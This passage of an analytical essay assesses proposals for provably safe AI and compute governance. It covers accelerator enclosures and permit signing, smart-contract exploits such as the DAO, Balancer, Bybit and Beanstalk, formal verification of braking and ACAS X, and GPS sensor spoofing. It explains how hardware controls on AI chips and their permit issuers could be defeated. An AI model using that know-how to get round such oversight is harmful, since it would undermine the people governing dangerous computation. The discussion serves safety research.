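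They argue that the system need only make cheating not worthwhile, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less worthwhile. The example is a poor one, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Their general point is still sound, and it can be quantified for Petrie's threat model. A project with a billion dollars that wants 10,000 chips can spend at most $100,000 on unlocking each one, including its share of the research. An enclosure that cost more than $100,000 per chip to defeat would stop the project, but Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

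## Contracts that execute by code

Even if an accelerator had an enclosure that nobody could defeat and that made it obey its installed rule, people would still have to write that rule, supply the facts it depends on and decide when to change it. Programmers have faced the same problems since 2015 with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without a bank or a court. Tegmark and Omohundro present provable contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts, so their record is the best evidence of how such rules hold up against attackers. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* traces the idea to Nick Szabo, who proposed in 1997 that hardware or software could enforce contracts in place of the law.

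### What a blockchain guarantees

A blockchain is a record that thousands of computers keep in agreement. On Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain for smart contracts, each contract has its own balance and stored data. It runs as follows:

1. A user signs a transaction that names the contract and gives it an input.
2. A validator, one of many participants who have each put down a deposit, collects transactions into a block and fixes their order.
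3. Every computer on the network runs the code in that order and rejects the block if its own result differs from the one in the block.
4. The validators vote. Once those with two thirds of the deposits approve the block, it is final, and validators who help to reverse it lose their deposits.

The guarantee is

new record = f(old record, ordered transactions)

where f combines the published code with Ethereum's own rules. It assumes that validators with at least two thirds of the deposits follow the rules, that nobody can forge signatures, and that the network's software is correct. It does not require any particular computer to be trustworthy, because someone who tampers with one only makes it disagree with the rest. A provable contract on a single chip lacks this protection.

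The guarantee covers only the calculation. The code may not do what its programmers intended, its inputs may be false, and the person whose key signed a transaction may not have understood it. Validators can also delay transactions or put them in an order that profits the validators.

Another advantage of smart contracts over contracts about machines is that the entry in a blockchain's record is the asset, so a contract moves money by changing the entry. A contract about an accelerator can only send the chip a signal, and relies on the chip's circuits to act on it. Attackers have taken billions of dollars from smart contracts despite these advantages.

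### The DAO's missing specification

The DAO was an investment fund without managers that ran on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and its investors were supposed to vote on how to spend it. According to its website, its code alone set the fund's terms.

An investor who wanted to leave could call a function that moved the investor's share into a separate fund, then made a payment to the investor's address, and then set the investor's balance to zero. An Ethereum address can belong to a contract, which runs its code when it receives a payment. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a contract that responded to the payment by calling the function again. The balance was not yet zero, so each repeated call moved the same share again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

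Ethereum's computers all ran the code correctly. The DAO's authors had intended a rule that they never wrote down formally:

total moved out for an investor ≤ that investor's share

An attempt to prove this would have failed at the payment, because the proof has to allow for any code the recipient might run. Setting the balance to zero before paying removes the fault.

### Balancer's proved and unproved properties

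Many smart-contract projects now pay for formal verification, as Omohundro notes, because errors can cost their users money. One of them was Balancer, an exchange whose contracts hold pools of several currencies. Depositors receive pool tokens, which entitle them to a share of the pool. Anyone can swap one of the pool's currencies for another at a price set by a formula.

The security company Certora formally verified some properties of Balancer's "stable pools" in 2022. On 3 November 2025, attackers robbed pools of this type on several blockchains. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* cites Balancer's post-mortem, which reports $121.1 million stolen and $45.7 million protected or recovered.

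The cause was a rounding error, which Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains. When a user asked for an amount of a currency, the contract multiplied that amount by a conversion rate, rounded the result down to a whole unit and charged for that. At a rate of 1.1, a user who takes 9,000,001 units pays for 9,900,001 instead of 9,900,001.1, a negligible discount. But a user who takes 9 units pays for 9 instead of 9.9, a discount of 9 per cent.

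These units are so small that the discount on nine of them is worth almost nothing. To profit from it, the attackers used another feature, which let users owe pool tokens until the end of a transaction. They borrowed a large number of pool tokens and swapped them for nearly all the currency in the pool. They then made dozens of tiny swaps in the almost empty pool, more than 65 in one transaction according to Rekt News' *Balancer*. Each underpayment slightly lowered the pool's value and therefore the price of pool tokens. Finally, the attackers bought back, at the lower price, the tokens they owed and kept the difference.

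| Property | Proved in 2022? | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Users' pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply. | yes | held |
| Nobody can create pool tokens without adding assets to the pool. | yes | held |
| Swapping one currency for another and back never yields a gain. | no | violated |
| No operation lowers the value of a single pool token. | no | violated |

If V is the value of the pool and N is the number of pool tokens, the last property requires

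V′/N′ ≥ V/N

where V′ and N′ are the values after any operation. The two proved properties restrict who can create and hold tokens, but they allow V to fall while N stays the same. Checking a proof before every action would not have helped either. If Balancer had required each user to prove that a swap satisfied the two verified properties, the attackers could have supplied valid proofs.

Certora had also replaced the pool's pricing functions with simpler versions to make the proofs manageable, and it now acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. In Balancer's redesigned third version, it proved that swapping back and forth yields no gain, but again only for simplified pools. The full calculations were too complex for its prover, so it added ordinary tests. Certora considers similar exploits highly unlikely, which is plausible because the new version also fixes the rounding direction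 in every calculation.

Balancer's developers had known about the rounding. A comment in the code predicted that its impact would be minimal, with no error at all unless other code changed the scaling factor. Rekt News, citing the security firm OpenZeppelin, reports that an update in September 2021 made this change to the pools that the attackers later robbed. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenZeppelin's audits covered versions from before the flaw. Trail of Bits had noticed similar rounding in a different type of pool in 2021 but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) concludes that rounding in the protocol's favour is no longer enough, and recommends that developers document and test every property the code should preserve.

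### When the right keys sign the wrong message

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept ether in a wallet controlled by a smart contract from the company Safe. The contract released money only if several authorised people signed. In February 2025, North Korea's Lazarus Group stole about $1.5 billion from the wallet, according to the FBI statement reported in Cybersecurity Help's *$1.5B Bybit heist linked to a compromised developer machine within Safe{Wallet} infrastructure*.

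The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter the website where Bybit's signers managed the wallet. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the site worked normally until Bybit was about to make a transaction from this wallet. The signers then saw a routine transfer, but the message they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet's contract by replacing the stored address of the code it runs with the address of the attackers' code.

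Avetisyan's *Safe Wallet Exposed in $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* reports Safe's announcement that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts. Sygnia's investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The contract had correctly checked that enough keys had signed a message. Bybit needed a stronger guarantee that enough people understood and wanted what the message would do, which no signature can establish.

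Requiring several signatures is a good defence only if the attacker has to deceive each signer separately. Bybit's signers relied on the same website, so one intrusion deceived them all. They could have checked the real message on their hardware devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without verifying the full details. This is normal behaviour, and Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to compare raw transaction data across several devices. It recommends a standard for displaying transactions in readable form.

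Automatic signing removes the person who could be deceived, but the signing system can still sign for attackers. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, another exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* explains that a signing system at Binance checks each withdrawal against company policy and then signs it. The analytics firm TRM Labs concluded that this system had signed for the attackers. According to Trail of Bits (2026), Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked. On Ethereum, some of the signatures were standing instructions to run the attackers' code, so the attackers needed no further signature to take money that arrived later.

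The issuer of accelerator permits would be exposed to the same attack. The verified signing device built by Athalye and colleagues keeps its key secret even from a hacked host computer, but it signs whatever that host sends. At 1.1 signatures a second, an attacker who controlled the host could obtain about 95,000 permits a day. Trail of Bits recommends checking each request on an independent system and setting limits that cannot be changed with the everyday signing key.

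Attackers can also spend weeks winning a signer's trust. Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO Audit Passed, $292M Left Anyway* describes such a campaign against the people who held keys for Drift, a trading platform that lost $285 million in April 2026. Two firms had audited Drift's code, and the code ran exactly as written, according to Zealynx's *Signer compromise*.

### The oracle problem

A smart contract can use only the data in the blockchain's record and in the transactions it receives. It cannot look up a price on a website, because thousands of computers have to repeat its calculation and the website might give them different answers. Somebody has to look up the price and submit it in a signed transaction. Programmers call whoever does this an oracle, and the difficulty of trusting them is called the oracle problem. The signature shows who reported the price but not whether the price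 is correct.

Contracts commonly guard against false reports by taking the median of many reports. If fewer than half the reporters lie, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. The contract can also hold a deposit from each reporter and confiscate it for a false report. With 21 reporters and deposits of $1 million each, an attacker would have to pay 11 of them about $11 million in total to cover their lost deposits. This is a strong deterrent if the contract controls $1 million, but not if it controls $1 billion. The contract also needs further reports to establish that someone lied, so a majority that lies together may keep its deposits.

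Accurate reports from oracles don't protect a contract if an attacker can change the fact being reported. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg placed large bets on a thinly traded currency through the lending platform Mango Markets, then drove up the currency's price by buying it elsewhere. The oracles correctly reported the higher price, and the platform let him borrow about $110 million against his bets.

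Events on one blockchain are also part of the outside world for a contract on another. Runtime Verification attributes the $292 million theft from KelpDAO in April 2026 partly to the attackers' precise understanding of how the system verified messages between blockchains.

An accelerator's permit contract would need oracles for almost everything a regulator cares about, such as who owns the chip, what it is computing and whether a court has suspended the owner's licence. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a meta-contract could require other contracts to obey local laws. Somebody would then have to report where each device is and which laws apply there, and anyone who bribed that person could change what the device is allowed to do. Sensors could supply some of these facts, but attackers can deceive sensors too.

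### Who can change a contract

Errors in a contract cannot be fixed if its code cannot be changed. During the attack on Balancer, an automatic control paused the newest pools within about 20 minutes of the first alert. Balancer could not stop the thefts from older pools because its right to pause them had expired. Rekt News counts 27 other projects that had copied the faulty code. The first copycat attack came 53 minutes after the original, and copycats were still active a week later.

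Programmers can make a contract changeable by splitting it in two. One part holds the money and the address of the other part, which contains the code. Whoever can replace the address can install any code and take all the money, as Bybit's attackers did.

A provable meta-contract, such as a voting rule or a "constitution", is supposed to control this power. Engineers could prove that no change takes effect unless it has passed the prescribed procedure. Smart-contract projects already use such procedures, so their experience shows how much protection that proof would give.

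The simplest procedure gives upgrade keys to n people and requires k of them to sign. An attacker has to corrupt k people to force through a harmful change, or corrupt or disable n − k + 1 to block a necessary repair. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. With seven key holders and a threshold of four, both numbers are four. If the threshold rises to six, forcing a change requires six people, but blocking a repair requires only two.

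Many projects instead let everyone who holds their tokens vote. In April 2022, an attacker used such a vote to rob Beanstalk, a project that issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's reserves, waited the required day, and then borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. In that transaction, the attacker used the money to obtain more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the reserves and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. The attack would not have violated a theorem that no emergency proposal passes without two thirds of the votes. Beanstalk should have counted only the tokens that people held before the proposal appeared, because tokens obtained with a later loan would then have carried no votes.

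That repair does not stop people from selling their votes. Trail of Bits explains that cryptography can keep ballots secret and let anyone check the count, but that coercion remains a problem when people vote outside a supervised polling station. Helios, one of the best-known cryptographic voting systems, is intended only for elections with a low risk of coercion. Many blockchain votes are entirely public, so a briber can easily check that a voter voted as agreed.

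Delays give people time to notice a harmful change and stop it. The DAO's attacker could not withdraw the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's community time to act. Beanstalk's one-day delay did not help because nobody recognised the danger in the proposal. Delays also hold up repairs. After the Balancer attack, a repair delayed by even an hour would have come too late to stop the first copycat.

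A better design lets a few people pause a contract immediately but delays any change that grants new powers. For the accelerator, the issuer could then stop signing permits at once but could relax the permit rules only after, say, 30 days. Trail of Bits adds an important test, checking that attackers who have the everyday key cannot use it to shorten or remove the delay.

Somebody also has to be able to change the meta-contract, unless it is permanent. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine that one at the highest level might encode basic human values. Making such a contract permanent would be frightening, but if it could be changed, control over it would be valuable. On blockchains, the final decision has rested with the people who run the network's computers. In July 2016, most of Ethereum's participants installed new software that moved the stolen ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors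 could recover it. A minority considered this a betrayal of the original rules and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. In 2025, the validators of Berachain stopped their entire blockchain and reversed the theft from an exchange built on Balancer's code, recovering $12.86 million.

These interventions helped many victims, but they required someone who could override contracts. After the Binance theft, companies that issue digital currencies and a few other bodies froze about $2.7 billion, according to a TRM Labs count cited in Live Trading News' *Binance*. Another $2.4 billion was in ether and bitcoin, which no company could freeze. Owners of accelerators would have less recourse than blockchain users. Ethereum users who dislike a change can keep running the old software, but an owner who disagrees with a rule in a chip's wiring would have to accept it or buy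 another chip.

### Omohundro's alternative to liability law

Omohundro argues that provable contracts should take over much of the work that liability law does today. Under liability law, people who suffer harm from a product can sue the company that made it, so companies have a reason to make their products safe. This deters a company from a dangerous act only if

p × d > b

where p is the probability that victims identify the company and win, d is the damages and b is the profit from the act. Omohundro expects AGI to make p very small. An AGI that breaks into computers can erase the records of what it did. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify such a model on a home computer and use it anonymously. Liability also has an older weakness, which is that d cannot exceed what the company owns. Even certain punishment may therefore not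 deter a company from risking a catastrophe.

His first remedy is a system of provenance records, in which cloud providers would sign hashes of the models and content made on their servers. Websites and drone makers would refuse anything without a valid record. People could then once again find out who was responsible for harm, at least among those who use the system. But he would rather prevent harm than punish it, so he wants provable contracts to check an AI's actions before they happen.

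He now allows these contracts to run on blockchains as well as on secure hardware, partly because it is much harder to protect a device that the attacker possesses. Using a blockchain would make the decision about an accelerator's permit more secure, since nobody could falsify it by tampering with one machine, but it would not secure the accelerator itself, whose circuits still have to act on the decision.

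Under liability law, a court can consider harm that nobody foresaw, whereas a provable contract enforces only the conditions its writers thought of. The DAO and Balancer followed their code exactly, and their users recovered money only because people intervened afterwards. Omohundro accepts that provable contracts need to work with the legal system and points to recent court cases on smart contracts as a guide, but these may not be easy to follow. A US jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025, partly because he had made no false statement to Mango Markets. It is more sensible to use provable contracts for narrow, precise rules and keep liability for everything else.

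### Rule writers, bribery and control of the off-switch

Omohundro suggests that bodies such as NIST could publish shared contracts for security and correctness, with AI systems helping to translate ordinary regulations into formal language. He cites estimates that a formal text is four to ten times as long as the informal original, so a 100-page regulation would become 400 to 1,000 pages that somebody has to check. Shared contracts would get more scrutiny than private ones, but an error in one would affect everybody who used it, as happened with Balancer and the 27 projects that imitated it.

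The people who write the rules may also serve the companies they regulate. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that corporations have become increasingly good at capturing regulators, and that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can take over its national government. They list the design of better institutions as an open research problem.

Omohundro has a stronger argument on bribery and coercion. He considers it ineffective and potentially dangerous to have a person approve an AI's important decisions, as many governments want, because people are too slow to follow a complex system and anyone whose approval matters becomes a target for manipulation, blackmail and bribes. Tegmark and Omohundro had made a similar point about nuclear weapons, that giving small groups the power to cause a catastrophe is risky. Omohundro therefore wants people to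 define the rules in advance and leave each decision to the contract. The thefts from Bybit and Drift support his view that approvers are a weak point.

Under his solution, attackers can still target the people who write the rules, hold the upgrade keys and report the facts. Corrupting them may also gain an attacker more than bribing an approver to let through one bad action, because a bad rule keeps letting bad actions through, as the standing instructions did in the Binance theft. His solution is still an improvement because rules change rarely, so an institution can publish each proposed change, let outsiders examine it and wait before applying it, which no one could do for thousands of decisions a second.

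Concentration of power is harder to avoid, because whoever issues the permits can stop every chip that needs one. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal lets a regulator give permit tokens to an approved project, which distributes them among its own machines. But those machines still stop if the regulator stops issuing tokens, so anyone who controls the regulator can also shut down a rival company or a hospital's computers.

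Petrie suggests dividing the issuer's key among several parties. Dividing it among several countries would help, but the same arithmetic applies as for upgrade keys. If six of seven countries had to sign every permit, five of them could not authorise a forbidden project, but any two could stop all the chips in the world by refusing to sign. A threshold of four would protect equally against both dangers. A proof about the contract cannot determine the right threshold, which depends on whether one is more afraid of dangerous computation or of a small group that can switch off everyone else's computers.

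## Sensors, machines and models of the physical world

A contract that moves money only has to change an entry in a record, but one that controls a vehicle, an aircraft or a DNA synthesiser depends on predicting what a machine will do. That requires a model of the physical process and sensors that report the machine's current state. Engineers have been proving theorems about moving machines since the 1990s, and the best of these theorems have exposed real design faults. They also show what happens to a guarantee when the physical system behaves differently from the model.

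### A theorem about braking

A program changes its variables in separate steps, while a vehicle's position and speed change continuously. A hybrid model combines the two. Differential dynamic logic, a formal language that André Platzer developed for such models, expresses a safety claim as

P → [α] Q

which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of α. Here α is a program that can contain differential equations as well as ordinary assignments, choices and loops.

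Suppose a vehicle is d metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. On each pass through its loop, the control program reads d and v and decides whether to brake or keep its speed. The vehicle then moves according to

d′ = −v, v′ = a

where a prime means "rate of change". The acceleration a is −b if the vehicle brakes and 0 if it does not. The program runs again after at most ε seconds. The safety condition Q is d ≥ 0.

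As with any loop, the proof needs an invariant. A suitable one is v² ≤ 2bd, which means that the vehicle can still stop in time. While it brakes,

rate of change of (2bd − v²) = 2b(−v) − 2v(−b) = 0

so 2bd − v² stays constant, and if it starts at zero or above it can never become negative. The proof doesn't even have to solve the equations of motion. Before the program decides to keep its speed, it has to check that the vehicle will still be able to stop ε seconds later. If the reading of d may be wrong by up to e metres, the condition for not braking is

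d (as read) ≥ v²/(2b) + vε + e

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. A lag of 0.2 seconds adds 4 metres, and a position error of 1 metre brings the total to 45. If the vehicle could also accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, it would need almost 47 metres.

The theorem covers every combination of distance and speed, which no amount of test driving could do, but it relies on a measured value for the braking deceleration b. On a wet road with braking of only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 80 metres to brake and 85 in total. If it waits until it is 45 metres from the obstacle, in the worst case it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s².

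A cautious designer could assume braking of 2.5 m/s² at all times. The vehicle would then be safe on wet roads and would keep 40 metres more distance than it needs on dry ones. The assumption would still fail on ice, where braking of 1 m/s² would require 205 metres.

### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is designed to prevent near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to find out when its advice is safe (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

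For each piece of advice, they derived a safe region, a set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. To avoid a near collision, she must gain 100 feet while the other aircraft is still more than 500 feet away. In the model, she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, so she reaches the advised rate within about three seconds and gains 100 feet within about five and a half. The advice has to come while the aircraft are still just over 6,000 feet apart. If she flies level for five seconds before reacting, it has to come when they are 5,000 feet farther apart.

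Jeannin and colleagues proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that no near collision can occur as long as every piece of advice from ACAS X respects its safe region. The theorem also requires a safe starting state, because two aircraft may already be so close that no advice can help. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) makes this condition explicit in its restatement of the theorem. The model assumes that ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder (the other aircraft) keeps a constant vertical speed.

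The real system looks up its advice in a huge table instead of calculating safe regions. A computer optimised the table to prevent collisions without disturbing pilots too often. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its points. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 97.7 per cent of the points were either safe or ones where no advice would have been safe. The other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice fell outside the safe region although different advice would have been safe.

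In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot climbs at the same rate. Without any advice, the two aircraft would pass through the same altitude long before they met, and would then pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 70 feet of her altitude. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving.

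Most of the 15 billion points are less alarming than this one, because the original safe regions assume that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a second theorem that allows for a later correction. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14 per cent of the table, depending on how quickly and how strongly the pilot responds. They call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because they checked only the points in the table, and in flight ACAS X blends the values of neighbouring points.

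Once engineers have proved a safe region, they can use it to check other controllers. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the ACAS X results to neural networks that give the same kind of advice. The method took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples. When a pilot was already following advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, one network advised descending at that rate instead. These results are encouraging for the 2023 proposal, in which neural networks were expected to be replaced because their inner workings are too messy to verify. For a narrow task with a proven safe region, checking the network's behavior may be enough.

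The early model's weakest assumption is that the intruder flies straight, since a frightened pilot will probably manoeuvre. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore treated the encounter as a game between two independent players. They proved that under certain conditions the pilot has a winning strategy, a way to avoid collision whatever the intruder does. The conditions include a limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration, because a pilot cannot reliably escape a more manoeuvrable aircraft. A theorem about a hostile opponent should take this form, covering every plan the opponent could make within a stated physical limit. The limit here is credible because an aircraft's engines and wings restrict its vertical acceleration.

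### What ModelPlex can do when the model is wrong

Because a model can fail to match the real machine, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer built ModelPlex, which checks during operation whether the machine still behaves as its model allows. ModelPlex derives a formula χ(x, x⁺) from the hybrid model, along with a proof that the formula is correct. If χ is true of the previous state x and the new state x⁺, some run of the model leads from x to x⁺. As long as χ holds at every step after a safe start, the safety theorem applies to the states the sensors measured, even if nobody has verified the control software.

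ModelPlex can also check a command before the machine carries it out. Jeannin and colleagues suggested a final check of this kind for ACAS X. It would compare the table's advice with the safe region and replace the advice if necessary. That would stop bad advice from reaching the pilot, provided the aircraft still fit the model.

When they do not fit, ModelPlex can detect the mismatch but may be unable to repair it. Suppose the vehicle on the wet road starts to brake when the program reads 45 metres, and the actual distance is 40 metres, the worst case. The model predicts that the vehicle will lose 1 m/s in the first 0.2 seconds, but it loses only 0.5 m/s, so χ is false and the alarm goes off. By then the obstacle is 36 metres away and the vehicle needs 76 metres to stop, so the alarm comes too late for braking to prevent a collision.

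If the vehicle had braked on the same wet road a minute earlier, with nothing ahead, the alarm would have been useful, because the program could have switched to b = 2.5 and slowed the vehicle to about 14 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 45 metres. ModelPlex can also look ahead and trigger a safe action before a deviation becomes dangerous, but someone has to specify in advance how large the deviation can be.

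The safe action needs its own justification. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with two controllers. A capable but untrusted controller runs the machine for as long as a simpler, more conservative one could still bring it back to safety. This check only has to look a step or two ahead, so it is much easier than proving that the untrusted controller will always be safe. But the check relies on a model to predict whether the conservative controller could recover the machine, and that controller has to work in whatever conditions made the main model fail. This is easy for the licensed accelerator, which can switch off, but an airliner at 30,000 feet has no equally simple safe action.

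### False readings

All of these checks use sensor readings, so an attacker can defeat them by making the sensors give false but plausible readings, which engineers call spoofing. If a vehicle's sensor reads 60 metres when the obstacle is 40 metres away, the vehicle keeps its speed, and neither the control program nor ModelPlex detects the error. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it allows for a sensor error of only 1 metre and this error is 20 metres.

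Satellite navigation is a well-known target because the signals are weak and civilian GPS signals carry no digital signature. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas, with the owner's permission, broadcast slightly stronger imitations of GPS signals from aboard a large yacht in the Mediterranean. The yacht's display falsely showed it drifting off course, and the crew steered it off course by correcting for the drift.

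Collision-avoidance systems have the same weakness. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could make TCAS, the system ACAS X is meant to replace, detect non-existent aircraft and give pilots false advice. CISA thought an attack outside the laboratory unlikely but had no fix. The ACAS X theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the other aircraft's position, so it does not apply to such an attack.

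A sensor can sign each reading together with a fresh nonce, as a chip does in remote attestation. An attacker who has taken over the network between the sensor and the controller then can't alter the readings or replay old ones. But a signature doesn't stop someone from holding a photograph in front of a camera or an ice pack against a thermometer, because the sensor will sign an accurate reading of conditions the attacker has staged.

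Europe's Galileo satellites now sign the navigation data they broadcast, which makes it much harder to forge a signal. But a receiver works out its position from when signals arrive, and an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them. If the attacker delays them all equally, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. Delaying one satellite's signal by a microsecond makes that satellite appear 300 metres farther away.

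Redundant sensors, like redundant proof checkers, help only to the extent that they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors of different kinds as a case where the failure rates might multiply. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million. But if the same fog blinds both in one case out of 10,000, they fail together at least a hundred times as often. An attacker who can deceive both sensors at once also makes them fail together.

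Using different kinds of sensor is better than using several copies of one, because the attacker needs a separate method for each. It is still hard to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, so it is more useful to calculate how large an error an attacker can cause without making the sensors disagree. Suppose a vehicle compares its satellite position with a wheel sensor that is accurate to 0.5 m/s and that the attacker cannot tamper with. False satellite signals can then shift the position by at most 5 metres in ten seconds without being detected. The designer can include those 5 metres and the error in speed in the braking formula, which raises the safe distance from 45 metres to about 52. This guarantee against spoofing depends on the wheel sensor staying secure, and it lasts only ten seconds because the hidden error keeps growing until the vehicle gets a position it can trust.

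### Can a guarantee cover the world?

Braking and collision avoidance are narrow problems with simple physics, but Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the method to powerful AI systems in general. In their framework, called guaranteed safe AI, a verifier uses a world model to predict the consequences of an AI's proposed output and compares them with a safety specification. Ideally, society should decide through collective deliberation how much risk the specification allows.

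They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers may miss a fault that an adversary later finds. They cite the history of bridges, where about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory has since reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison shows how valuable physical models can be, but it is weaker evidence about protection against attackers, who deliberately look for weak points, than about protection against wind and traffic.

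Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He is right that the problem moves, but moving it helps when the new question is easier to answer. In the braking example, the question changed from whether the vehicle will stop, which no test programme could fully answer, to how well it brakes, which a few afternoons on a wet test track can answer. His objection holds for an AI that can act anywhere on the internet, because nobody knows which quantities to measure.

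In 2024 Andrew Dickson made a more detailed case against the whole approach. He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols and that no engineered system today has a formal guarantee of its physical behaviour. One of his examples is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

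This is a fair correction to anyone who expects a proof to guarantee a landing, but proofs about physical models can still be useful, as the timing fault in ACAS X demonstrates. Jobst Heitzig asked a sharper question on a mailing list, in reply to Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*: if every model is somewhat wrong, what does the guarantee cover? The braking formula suggests that the answer depends on whether engineers have a sound bound on the error. If they do, they can include it in the theorem, as with the 1 metre of position error, and the conclusion holds for the real vehicle. Without such a bound, the theorem guarantees something only about the model.

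Omohundro's reply to Dickson is more optimistic about physics. He holds that the known fundamental laws already describe everything that happens in ordinary life, that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in those laws, and that researchers are now writing some of these models in Lean. Others in the discussion answered that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental laws, and instead choose approximations case by case and use measurements to find out which ones work. The critics have the stronger argument, because nobody calculates a tyre's grip from quantum theory, and even someone who could would still need to know how much water is on the road.

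Omohundro makes a stronger argument when he says that people can design systems to be provable. Engineers can choose simple mechanisms and generous margins, then prove that a specified class of adversaries cannot violate a specified rule. They don't have to verify arbitrary machines, just as they don't have to verify arbitrary software. The small security devices that Athalye and colleagues verified support this argument. It applies to locks, chips and permit circuits because people design them, but not to weather, human bodies or crowds.

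Dickson argues that the most serious threats involve things that are hard to model. To predict whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people, for instance, one would have to know who will read it and what they will do with it. David Manheim replied that Dickson was attacking a far more ambitious proposal than the one Tegmark and Omohundro had made, since many of their examples are narrow, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or a chip that stops working outside a permitted area. A narrow property can be provable when a broad one is not, but Manheim's reply does not establish whether enough narrow properties would together ensure safety.

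Finally, Dickson argues that a prediction needs complete data about the starting state, which nobody can collect. He mentions a project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this well by noting that a model can be accurate without being exact. Showing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees requires upper limits on the starting temperature and the heat supplied, not the position of every molecule. The ACAS X theorem likewise requires only that the aircraft start somewhere inside the safe region.

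This answer depends on small uncertainties staying small, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, and a bound that wide excludes almost nothing. Ammann accepts this point and considers the framework best suited to well-understood fields that chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

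She also limits it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. This restriction is sensible, because an attacker who knows physics that the model leaves out can do things the theorem does not cover. It is also a large retreat from the 2023 claim, which was about attackers of any intelligence.

Her reply does not fully answer Dickson's practical question of how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof. Ammann points to cryptographic authentication and to protected hardware such as flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne hope to build. But they judge that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, so this part of the guarantee depends on how well the enclosure resists attack.

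### Two specifications for a DNA synthesiser

Much of the disagreement comes from two different claims that people make about the same machine. A DNA synthesiser receives a sequence as text and produces the corresponding molecule. One possible specification is

A: for every order s, if s matches an entry on the list L, the machine refuses s.

Another is

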